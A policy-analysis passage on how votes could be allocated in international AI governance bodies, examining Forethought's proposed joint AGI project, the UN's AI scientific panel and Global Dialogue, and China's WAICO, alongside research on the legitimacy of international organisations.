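A body with weighted votes has to choose what earns a vote before anyone can argue about thresholds. The table compares shares for six states. The GDP figures are the IMF's 2025 estimates at market exchange rates, and the population figures are the UN's projections for the same year. The computing capacity figures are the UN scientific panel's estimates for the largest AI supercomputers. The last column gives current IMF votes, which result from several measures and a long negotiation.

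| State | Equal votes | GDP | AI computing capacity | Population | IMF votes today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 26% | about 75% | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | about 15% | 17% | 6.1% |
| United Kingdom | 0.5% | 3.4% | within the 10% left for all other states | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| India | 0.5% | 3.5% | within the 10% left for all other states | 18% | 2.6% |
| Nigeria | 0.5% | 0.2% | close to 0 | 2.9% | 0.5% |
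| Barbados | 0.5% | 0.007% | close to 0 | 0.003% | 0.05% |

How countries rank by voting power depends on the measure used to allocate votes. Britain would have about 14 times as many votes as Nigeria if votes were allocated by GDP, but less than a third as many if they were allocated by population. India and Britain would have almost the same number by GDP, while India would have about 21 times as many by population. In the IMF, Britain has about 50% more votes than India, mostly because of past negotiations.

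The measure used to weight votes also determines who can pass or block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. By computing capacity, the United States could pass it alone. By GDP, the United States could not block it alone but could with China. By population, China and India could block it together, and the American vote would seldom matter. The choice between GDP and computing power is enough to decide whether the United States has a dominant position or only a strong one, though supporters of contribution-weighted votes often speak as if contribution were a single quantity.

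Even how to measure GDP is open to dispute. At exchange rates that adjust for prices, China has a larger economy than the United States, with about a fifth of the world's output against roughly 15%. This is why the IMF blends these rates with market exchange rates.

Computing capacity is harder to measure because companies and governments do not disclose all of their machines. It is also unclear which state the capacity should count for. American companies are building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and the votes for these would go to the Emirates if capacity were counted by location but to the United States if it were counted by ownership. Basing votes on computing capacity would also give states an incentive to build more of the computers that train dangerous AI, which the body is meant to limit.

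Negotiators would probably combine several measures, as the IMF does, but they would then argue over the weights instead. The weights can look technical and still decide who has a veto. If GDP, computing capacity and population counted equally, the United States would have about 35% of the votes and China about 16%. The United States, but not China, could then block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. If computing capacity counted for a quarter and the other two measures split the rest, the American share would fall to about 30%, too little for a veto.

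### An AI project with a 52% shareholder

The most detailed proposal for contribution-weighted votes over AI is Forethought's January 2026 note on a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The note defines AGI as systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s. Members would invest in the project, receive shares and agree to stop training frontier models outside it.

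Voting shares would follow equity. The United States would hold 52%. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning they neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. These countries would split half of that 10% equally and half in proportion to population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

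Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Its Banzhaf index for these decisions is 100%, and everyone else's is 0%. The eight other founders would be like B and C when A has 51 votes. Forethought intends this. Its core idea is that other countries should have real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

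For major decisions, the note requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what values to train into it. If countries bought the whole 23%, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach two-thirds of the votes. The eight other founders together would have only 0.3 points more than that, so they could do without one of them only if it held no more than 0.3 points. Any four founders could also block a major decision by refusing to agree, however many votes supported it.

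Pausing a training run is not on Forethought's list of major decisions. One of Forethought's main arguments for the project is that a single developer with a large lead could slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. Under the proposed rules, the United States would mostly decide alone whether to pause. Other members could influence that decision only through the project's general safety policy, which needs a two-thirds majority.

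### The shares that cannot vote

Much depends on who buys the 23% for sale. Forethought invites companies worth more than $1 trillion, most of them American, to join, and they may well be more willing to pay than most governments. If companies bought the entire 23% and their shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds.

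The United States holds two-thirds of the vote on its own as long as voting countries have bought no more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. If they bought two points, it would need at least one partner. Because the shares are to be sold in stages, the United States would also hold two-thirds at the start, before any sale, when the project would choose its first company, admit or exclude its first members and decide who is in good standing.

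It is also unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. Forethought's draft treaty allots votes in proportion to equity, which suggests that the 10% would. But the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and lists only profits, access to models and promises of protection for non-members in good standing. The table shows the result under each reading.

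| Who can vote | Points that count | US share | Points the US needs from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the 23%, and the reserved 10% votes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries buy the 23%, and the reserved 10% does not vote | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the reserved 10% votes | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the reserved 10% does not vote | 67 | 77.6% | none |

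If the reserved shares carried no votes, companies would have to buy only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two-thirds alone. They are much more likely to do that than to buy almost everything on offer.

In all of these cases, the United States would still need the approval of five of the other eight founders. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix lacks this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. Under that text, if companies held the 23%, the United States could amend the treaty alone. It could also decide alone which countries were in good standing, and so which of them kept their shares.

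The missing rule matters even if companies buy no shares. This calculation treats the United States, the other founders, the countries in good standing and the countries that buy shares as four voting blocs. If all shares carry votes and decisions need only two-thirds of them, the Banzhaf indices are 60% for the United States, 20% for the other founders, 20% for the buyers and 0% for the countries in good standing. The United States can win with the other founders (67 points) or with the buyers (75), but not with the countries in good standing (62), whose 10 points never change a result. If the founders' approval is also necessary, the United States and the other founders have 50% each, so Forethought's omission of this requirement cuts the other founders' index from 50% to 20%.

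The draft treaty also omits two physical safeguards that the note proposes. One is a set of kill switches in the project's data centres, which the leaders of every founding country could use. The other is to split the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would probably restrain the United States better than votes, because a government that broke the voting rules would still lack a working model. It would also be harder to get Washington to accept them. Forethought describes the note as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details, so the omissions are probably oversights. Still, treaties bind states through their text, and this draft omits each of the plan's safeguards against the largest shareholder.

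### Would India get a seat?

The project's board would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment. India, the world's most populous country, is not a founder, so it would need reserved or purchased shares to qualify.

If all 184 UN members outside the founding group were in good standing, each would receive about 0.027% from the equal half of the reserved shares. India has just under a fifth of these countries' population, so it would receive about 0.98% from the other half. Its total would be 1.01%, just above the threshold. If the founders also took part in the distribution, India's share would fall to about 0.9%. If China kept training its own frontier models and lost its good standing, India's share would rise to about 1.2%. Whether India's 1.46 billion people had a representative on the board would therefore depend on whether officials read the clause as including the founders,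 and on what China did.

India might not qualify for a seat even at 1.01%, because the threshold refers to investment and the reserved shares are free. Forethought expects the largest training runs to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. One percent of a single run would then be $10 billion, about eight times what India's government committed to its national AI programme in 2024. India could afford this if it thought the seat was worth it. But the United States could win most of the board's votes alone, and India would also give up the right to train its own frontier models, a right Jaishankar had defended at the UN.

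Nigeria would receive about 0.19% of the shares and Barbados about 0.027%, too little for either to come close to a seat. Barbados would still have about four times its share of world GDP because of the equal half, which works like the IMF's basic votes. Forethought does not specify how the eight founders would split their 15%, but a split by GDP would leave New Zealand with about 0.2%, also too little for a seat.

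### Why Forethought accepts an unrepresentative project

Forethought calls its founding group "very restricted" and says it is not happy about this. It chose the founders for practical reasons. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence, and the other four founders are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan is also essential, but Forethought left it out to make Chinese participation more likely. Forethought assumes the United States would reject China as a founder, so its plan would let China join later.

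The main defence of giving countries other than the US 48% of the votes is that they would otherwise probably have no formal say. Forethought thinks the likely alternative is American dominance, through either a government project or private companies. It concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, but considers it less feasible and fears deadlock in the Security Council.

This defence works only where the 48% can affect a decision. Other countries would gain cheap access to models, a share of profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. For many governments, these benefits may matter more than a vote. But the project making that promise could also withdraw a country's good standing, and in some cases the United States could do so alone. The other founders have a much better case for joining than India or Barbados, provided the treaty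 includes the rule on founders' approval.

The comparison also assumes that the United States would agree to 52% but not to less. That may be correct, but accepting the kill switches would be a much bigger concession than accepting a lower share of votes. A government willing to let New Zealand's leaders switch off data centres in Texas would presumably also accept a rule that no member can pass a major decision alone.

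The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model ties influence to share ownership instead of creating an intergovernmental project. One or more companies would develop AGI, and individuals, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them. Share classes could carry different numbers of votes, from one per share to 1,000 in Bostrom's illustration, with the stronger classes reserved for certain founders or for citizens of countries that accept a common framework on responsible AI. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that a project owned only by the United States would exclude almost 96% of humanity. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect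 equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts a national American project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, both extremely unequal. Norway, with its large sovereign wealth fund, and rich individuals anywhere would do well under this model, while Barbados would have no reserved shares and could buy only what it could afford.

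## AI bodies that give each state one vote

Two institutions give each member state one vote on AI. One is the United Nations, whose General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual forum on AI in 2025. The other is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty organisation that China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, which gives each member one vote in its council. No AI body yet allots votes by money or computing power.

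### Choosing the UN's 40 scientists

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325 (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on the benefits and dangers of AI and publish one summary report a year, which should inform policy without prescribing any. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

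Secretary-General Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates who answered an open call. They included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay, which often votes with Washington, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

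The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about later binding rules, which could take their definitions from a scientific assessment that most governments accept. Many supporters of an equal vote also expect early definitions to last, so they want to take part now.

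The majority had less influence over the panel than the 117–2 vote suggests. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so in practice a government that objected to one scientist had to accept or reject all 40. Guterres and the officials who screened the candidates made the real selection. But Guterres needed a majority, which gave him a reason to include enough scientists from the Global South. If votes had been weighted by computing power, the United States could have rejected the list alone.

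Losing the vote did the United States little harm. Two Americans sit on the panel, the most the rules allow from any country, and its reports are not binding. The panel's members published their preliminary report in July 2026 and undertook in it to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Governments' equal votes help decide who sits on the panel, but governments have no say over what it writes. By contrast, they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, line by line and by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. Keeping governments out of the AI panel's writing makes sense if a majority of them is a poor judge of technical questions.

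### A dialogue without votes

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Governments may use it to discuss safe and trustworthy AI, the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries, human rights, open-source models, and how different national rules can work together. They cannot adopt rules there. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, close the meeting with a summary. States do not vote on it, so no government can block it or be made to accept it.

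Each state has an equal right to speak, but there are no decisions to vote on. Guterres said many participants had never joined a discussion on AI before, so for them the right to speak was new. But the two diplomats who co-chair choose which points go into the summary, the only written result, so they have more influence over it than any other delegation.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may be more contentious. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The United States can decline to join these understandings. Other states could then turn to the Assembly and vote, as they did in November on Russia's draft resolution. That draft passed in committee by a much narrower margin than the list of scientists, because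 European governments that had supported the list opposed it. Equal votes therefore do not give the Global South a fixed majority for every proposal.

### WAICO's rules and members

China proposed WAICO in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). One was Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who warned the Security Council against gatekeeping two months later. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 12 August China counted 38 founding members.

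The Russian foreign ministry has published the agreement. Anna Sytnik describes its main terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column for the newspaper Kommersant. She sits on an expert council that advises Russia on BRICS, and Russia is a founding member of WAICO, so her criticisms carry more weight than a Western rival's would.

By her account, each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. It deals only with civilian AI. The only other permanent body is a secretariat, and members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. The council's stated functions include bringing technical standards closer together, making AI systems work with each other and encouraging open-source development, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества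 в сфере ИИ* (2026). None of these functions would let the council stop a training run or send inspectors into a data centre.

WAICO's money comes from members' annual contributions, joint projects, and voluntary donations by governments, companies and individuals. The council must approve these donations. Sytnik points out that the agreement does not limit the share that one donor may provide. It also does not require donations to be published or set a procedure for conflicts of interest.

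No G7 or EU country has signed. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore is considering an invitation. Seven of the eleven BRICS states have joined, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. The declaration from the BRICS summit in Delhi in September welcomes the AI conference at which Xi announced WAICO but does not mention the organization.

Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition. The WAICO agreement allows this. But Washington has drafted a warning that members of its coalition could lose their membership if they also join the rival Chinese system, according to Sytnik, who notes that no procedure for expelling them exists. Kazakhstan might therefore lose access to American technology by keeping its equal vote in WAICO.

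On 6 November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, through the NPC Standing Committee, which acts for its legislature between annual sessions. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it too. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it, and may have confused the two.

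Sytnik wrote in the autumn that many founders had not finished ratifying. Under most treaties only states that have ratified can vote, so the first council may have far fewer than 38 members. The early ratifiers, led by China, would then choose the first chair and staff the secretariat before most African members could vote.

WAICO held its first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. They also condemned the military use of AI, which is outside the organisation's mandate. The newspaper reported that some members welcomed the ethics proposal, but mentioned no decisions.

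### What equality costs China

If all 38 founders vote, a decision without consensus needs 26 votes, and 13 members can block it. China has one vote and no veto, so it would need 12 allies to stop a proposal. The African founders, voting together, would need only one. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists ten African states among the first signatories, and Togo and Sudan bring the total to 12.

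If votes had been allocated by economic size, China would have held almost two-thirds of them, since its GDP is nearly twice that of the other founders combined on the IMF's estimates for 2025. It could have passed nearly anything with one or two small partners, and would have been about as dominant as the United States would be in Forethought's AGI project. By accepting equal votes, China gave up a great deal of formal power.

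A sceptic can reply that China gave up control over very little. When China founded an organisation with serious money to spend, it kept a veto. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016, lends for roads, ports and power grids. China holds about 26% of its votes, and the most important decisions need 75%, so China can block them, as the United States can in the IMF. WAICO's council has no comparable fund to distribute and cannot give binding orders to a Chinese company, so China could ignore a vote by 37 members that it should share its best chips.

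The New Development Bank, which the original BRICS states set up in Shanghai, gave its five founders equal votes although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. Each founder also subscribed the same sum, $10 billion, so votes matched contributions there too. The rules of both banks suggest that China accepts equal votes when members pay equally or when the body has little power over it.

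Some stronger organisations also give each state one vote. The WTO and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both do so, and both have binding rules. But large states have other protection there. The WTO works by consensus, and American law lets the president refuse chemical weapons inspections. WAICO's founders did not need such protection because so little was at stake.

Even a body with limited powers does not win every state's support. The UN panel has less authority than WAICO, yet the United States voted against it. Washington opposes global governance of AI in principle, and if it expects a weak body to gain power, it has no more reason to join that body than a strong one. Limited powers can explain why China offered equal votes and why 37 other states accepted, but they would not be enough to bring in the United States, the other main frontier AI state.

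Both institutions also leave out the uses of AI that the great powers guard most closely, including military ones. Trump and Xi discussed human control of military operations with each other in the same month as the UN committee's vote. Neither the UN Dialogue nor WAICO's council would have had any authority on the subject.

### The advantage of the host

Equal votes matter only after a proposal reaches the council, and the host can influence much of what happens before that. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the official copy of the agreement and receives the ratifications. The agreement requires members to consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and staff the secretariat, but Sytnik notes that it does not require the chair to rotate between regions. WAICO intends to help coordinate technical standards but has no permanent panel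 of independent experts, so a small ministry that receives a draft standard will often have only the secretariat's judgment to rely on.

China is also offering benefits that the council does not control. Sytnik lists 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. A government that receives these benefits has a reason not to oppose China on a standard that matters more to Beijing than to itself. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI. It can do so without a binding vote if a country's engineers train on Chinese systems and its ministries adopt Chinese specifications.

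Other members' one real check is that the council must approve voluntary donations. If consensus fails, 13 of the 38 founders could refuse a Chinese gift that came with unwelcome conditions. This partly serves the purpose of a cap on donors. But the governments best placed to refuse a gift also need the money most, and refusing would leave them with fewer projects.

Each member of the World Health Organization has one vote in its assembly, which approves the budget. But in 2020 and 2021, members' compulsory dues covered only about 16% of that budget, and donors had earmarked much of the rest for purposes they chose. Because a majority cannot set priorities without controlling the money, the members agreed in 2022 to aim for dues that cover half of the core budget by the end of the decade. WAICO's founders could have set a similar limit on reliance on donations but did not.

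Hosting an organisation and paying the largest share of its costs does not guarantee control. The United States does both at the UN and still lost the vote on the panel. A determined majority can also work around a host. When the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, before the General Assembly's 2025 annual session, the Assembly voted to let him speak by video. It helped that the UN is 80 years old, recruits staff worldwide, and receives more than three-quarters of its regular budget from members other than the United States. WAICO has none of these advantages yet, and if China ends up paying most of its costs, it could halt the organisation's work by withholding the money.

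Beijing replies to its critics that the problem lies in existing AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented and that current arrangements are fragmented. It treats China's ratification within four months as proof of sincerity. Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the launch and described WAICO as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised practical cooperation and help with building capacity, and invited more countries to join.

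Before Trump's visit to Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote that China would welcome the United States, its main rival, as a member of WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If Washington had accepted, the two leading states in frontier AI would together have held 2 of 39 votes. Xie could be fairly sure that it would refuse, so China risked little by making the offer. Still, the offer distinguishes WAICO from Pax Silica, whose members promise to favour "trusted partners".

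The reply is strong on membership. WAICO is open to every state, whatever its political system, and gives Lesotho the same vote as China, which no American AI initiative has offered. The reply is much weaker on the secretariat and funding, because members of an open organization may still not know who drafts the standards or who pays for the staff. China could answer those complaints without giving up much by accepting a cap on its share of the funding, a public list of donors and an independent scientific panel like the UN's.

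India's choice suggests that an equal vote alone is not enough to attract members. It could have the same vote as China by signing up to WAICO and paying annual dues, but it has stayed out. India wants to speak for the Global South itself, which is partly why it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, so its absence is not purely a judgement on WAICO's rules. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO proved to be genuinely multilateral and gave its members real influence over decisions. India's membership may come up in 2027, when China takes over the chair of BRICS.

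## What experience shows about acceptance and results

India's decision to stay out of WAICO is only one case, but both sides rely on general claims about how organisations work. Supporters of equal votes expect governments and the public to accept decisions more readily when every state has the same say. Supporters of contribution-weighted votes expect better results from bodies that their strongest members control. Researchers have tested parts of both claims by surveying diplomats and the public. The UN budget is another test, because in 1985 the United States tried to replace equal votes on it with weighted ones.

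### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being outvoted

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, compares voting rules by two kinds of cost. *Decision costs* come from the difficulty of reaching agreement and include the loss of good measures that too few members support. *Exploitation costs* fall on outvoted members when a majority passes a measure that harms them more than it helps everyone else.

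Suppose an AI body has two frontier states and eight other members. The eight propose a strict cap on training runs that would leave each frontier state worse off by 50 and each of the others better off by 10. With equal votes and majority rule, the cap passes by eight to two, and the members as a whole lose 20, which is an exploitation cost.

Suppose a milder cap costs each frontier state 30 and still benefits the eight others by 10 each, for a net gain of 20. Under unanimity, either frontier state can block it. The eight could pay the frontier states 60 in compensation and still gain, but they would have to agree on who pays. Either frontier state could also demand more than it stands to lose. Forethought's *Lit review of some international organisations* quotes Posner and Sykes, who say that under unanimity even a state that gains from a decision can refuse its consent until the others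 pay it. If the cap fails for any of these reasons, the lost 20 is a decision cost.

If the two frontier states held 60% of the votes, they could block both caps and pass measures that hurt the other eight states more than they helped the frontier states.

In a body with a few strong members and many weak ones, a low voting threshold reduces decision costs, since persuading 97 of 193 governments is much easier than persuading all of them, but a high threshold reduces exploitation costs. When members have similar interests, a state that loses one vote will probably win the next. Frontier states and everyone else, however, would be on opposite sides of many votes about training limits, so whichever group held the majority could repeatedly exploit the other. Posner and Sykes predict stricter voting rules in organisations whose members differ more, and in those that include poor states rather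 than only rich ones. For a global AI body, their prediction implies a large supermajority or even consensus.

Most large organisations nevertheless use majority voting, as Blake and Payton found. Some limit exploitation in other ways. For example, the General Assembly's resolutions rarely bind anyone. The GATT gave each member one vote, and Forethought explains that Western powers joined because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. The planned International Trade Organization would also have given each member one vote, but it never came into being, which Forethought attributes to the lack of weighted votes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same powers accepted equal votes in the GATT. The trade organisation's charter was much more ambitious, with chapters on employment, investment and cartels, so being outvoted there would have mattered more.

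Weak states also bargain for the right to leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 41% of organisations that decide by unanimity have an exit clause, compared with 57% of those that use majority voting with equal votes. The figures come from a study by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans of organisations created between 1945 and 2014. The right to leave an AI body would be very useful to a frontier state that disliked a training limit, but of little use to Barbados, which would face the same dangers outside.

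The theory fits AI badly in one respect. Posner and Sykes reason that unanimity keeps exploitation costs low because a unanimous decision must leave every state better off than the status quo. But if an AI body decides nothing, companies can still release a dangerous model, which can harm people in other countries even though no one outvoted their governments. A rule that makes decisions rare would protect frontier states from exploitation but leave everyone else exposed to that harm.

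Posner and Sykes consider all existing voting systems unsatisfactory and suggest that a new one, quadratic voting, could in theory solve the problem. Members would buy votes on each decision at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so five votes would cost 25 and ten would cost 100. The fifth vote alone would cost 9 and the tenth 19, and a member would stop buying when the next vote cost more than it was worth. A member with twice as much at stake would therefore buy about twice as many votes, which is close to what Brighouse and Fleurbaey want. But the system measures stakes in money. A rich state can spend more than a poor one to prevent the same harm, so Barbados might buy few votes even on a decision that threatened its survival. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unusual to adopt soon.

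### When weak members gain from giving up votes

Supporters of contribution-weighted votes can point to a theoretical argument that weak members may benefit from having fewer votes. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith 2021, preliminary draft) models a body like the World Bank, in which a secretariat recommends projects and the members vote on them. The dominant state cares only about a project's political value to it, while the other members care only about its development value. The secretariat wants as many projects approved as possible and dislikes having them voted down.

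In the model, if the other members hold nearly all the votes, the secretariat becomes too cautious and recommends too few projects. The other members can do better by ceding a substantial share of the votes to the dominant state, whose money they also need. They then have to tolerate some projects that mainly serve its interests, and they will leave if there are too many. A very expert secretariat can also drive the dominant state away, because members follow the secretariat's advice and the state can no longer get its favourite projects approved.

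A jointly funded AI project would resemble this model fairly closely. In a safety regulator, however, the other members most want restraint from the dominant state, and giving it more votes makes restraint less likely. The result about expertise is more worrying for a regulator. If the inspectors became good enough to prove that a particular American or Chinese model was dangerous, that country's government would have more reason to leave. Nobody has tested either prediction on an AI body, and the model uses deliberately extreme assumptions about what each party wants.

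### What delegates think of their own organisations

In *Who performs better?*, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed about 1,000 delegates to 49 international organisations. Delegates rated how well their own organisation solves problems and how legitimate what it produces is. The researchers then looked for organisational features associated with high or low ratings.

According to Forethought's summary, delegates rated regional organisations above global ones on both legitimacy and problem-solving. They also gave higher ratings on both where diplomats try to persuade each other instead of only bargaining. Organisations that gave access to outsiders such as companies and campaign groups scored higher on legitimacy, and those with an independent secretariat scored higher on problem-solving. Delegates thought their organisation solved problems less well where the rules required consensus,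 as one would expect if consensus takes a lot of time and effort to reach.

Forethought mentions no effect of equal or weighted votes on either rating, which gives little support to the view that the distribution of votes decides whether an organisation works. A global AI body would start at a disadvantage because of its size, and its founders might gain more from a strong secretariat and good debates than from an ideal voting formula.

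These ratings come from insiders, who may flatter their own organisation or blame its rules for failures that have other causes. The ratings also cannot show that consensus makes an organisation less effective, because states may insist on consensus for the hardest subjects, where any rule would produce poor results.

The lawyer Stephen Zamora argued in 1980 that the most efficient agencies are the least democratic, meaning those with weighted votes. He also observed that these agencies operate with the most consensus, and he gave reasons that have little to do with votes: their tasks are well defined and do not threaten individual members, they have objective criteria for decisions, and their secretariats are highly competent. A body that limited frontier AI would directly threaten its strongest members, and its experts might disagree about whether a model was dangerous. Weighted votes alone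 would therefore not give it the advantages that Zamora saw in the development banks.

### What raises public confidence

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested whether people have more confidence in an organisation when they learn something good about it. From September to November 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people, split fairly evenly among Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They assigned respondents at random to seven groups. Six read a short statement about an organisation before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10, and a control group rated it without reading anything. Each respondent did this three times, for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

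Three of the statements were about procedure and three were about performance. The table shows the average difference in confidence between each group and the control group across the three subjects.

| What the statement said about the organisation | Type | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It has good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
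| It makes decisions openly | Procedure | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | Performance | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | Performance | 0.368 |
| It gives an equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant overall, so people care about both input and output. An equal say had the smallest effect, about half that of strengthening democracy at home, and it was not significant for any of the three subjects separately. For the IMF, it was the only statement that did not significantly raise confidence, which is striking because the IMF is the only one of the three organisations where unequal votes are a constant source of complaint. For the UN's work on conflict, only the two statements about democracy had a significant effect, and for climate change none did.

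This is weak support for the claim that people will accept an AI body because each state has an equal vote. It is not evidence that they would accept unequal votes, because Dellmuth and colleagues never told anyone that an organisation gave some states more power. They used only positive statements, although people react more strongly to negative ones. Some respondents may also have assumed that the UN already treats states equally, so the statement told them nothing new. An earlier study by the political scientist Tana Johnson found that organisations seem less legitimate when they give major powers such as the United States and Russia a special say, for example through a veto. People may therefore take an equal say for granted and notice it mainly when it is missing.

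Another experiment, by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, found that people see global environmental governance as more legitimate when civil society groups take part. Dellmuth and Tallberg later studied seven organisations in the same four countries as the 2016 survey, and again found that information about both procedure and performance changed people's beliefs. An AI body could gain public confidence by opening its meetings and admitting outside groups, whatever its voting rule.

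Climate change may be the closest of the three subjects to frontier AI, because emissions in some countries create risks for people everywhere. Dellmuth (2019), in *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, concludes from survey evidence that trust in global climate institutions depends on citizens' political beliefs and not on how the institutions work. If people come to see AI the same way, some supporters of a government hostile to global regulation may distrust an AI regulator under any voting rule. Another explanation, from the 2016 study, is that people do not examine the UN climate body's procedures closely because it has little authority. On this view, an AI regulator that could stop a training run would have to meet higher standards, because it would have a great deal of authority.

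### Letting people redesign the UN

For *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019 to choose between different versions of the UN. The researchers randomly varied the features of each version across nine areas of design, including how votes are divided among countries, who can veto decisions and how binding decisions are. They could then estimate how much each feature made a version more or less popular.

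Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, written by the same researchers, reports that the least popular feature in all six countries was a rule that decisions bind only the members that accept them. Respondents wanted binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters as well as on security. They also favored adding a second chamber over keeping a UN made up only of government representatives, especially if citizens elected the chamber's members directly.

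People's opinions on vetoes followed their country's position. Respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to support the veto their governments already have, while respondents in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present arrangement. On average, people did not want to abolish vetoes, and both groups favoured extending them to other major countries. The published summary gives more detail on vetoes than on how votes should be shared, but the study's general conclusion is that preferences on both vary with whether people's own country would gain or lose influence.

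These results give some support to the case for an equal vote, since the public seems to want a stronger and more representative UN. But the support for more vetoes suggests that people do not see equality among states as inviolable. It is also easier to support binding decisions in a survey than after losing a vote. The respondents were not considering a specific limit on their country's companies, and neither this experiment nor the one in 2016 asked about AI.

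Public opinion is also only loosely connected to what governments do. The American respondents shared the general dislike of voluntary rules, but the Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI altogether. Citizens in China and Russia have few ways to make their governments act on their views. Evidence about what governments accept has to come from what they sign, what they pay and which decisions they obey.

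### The Kassebaum Amendment

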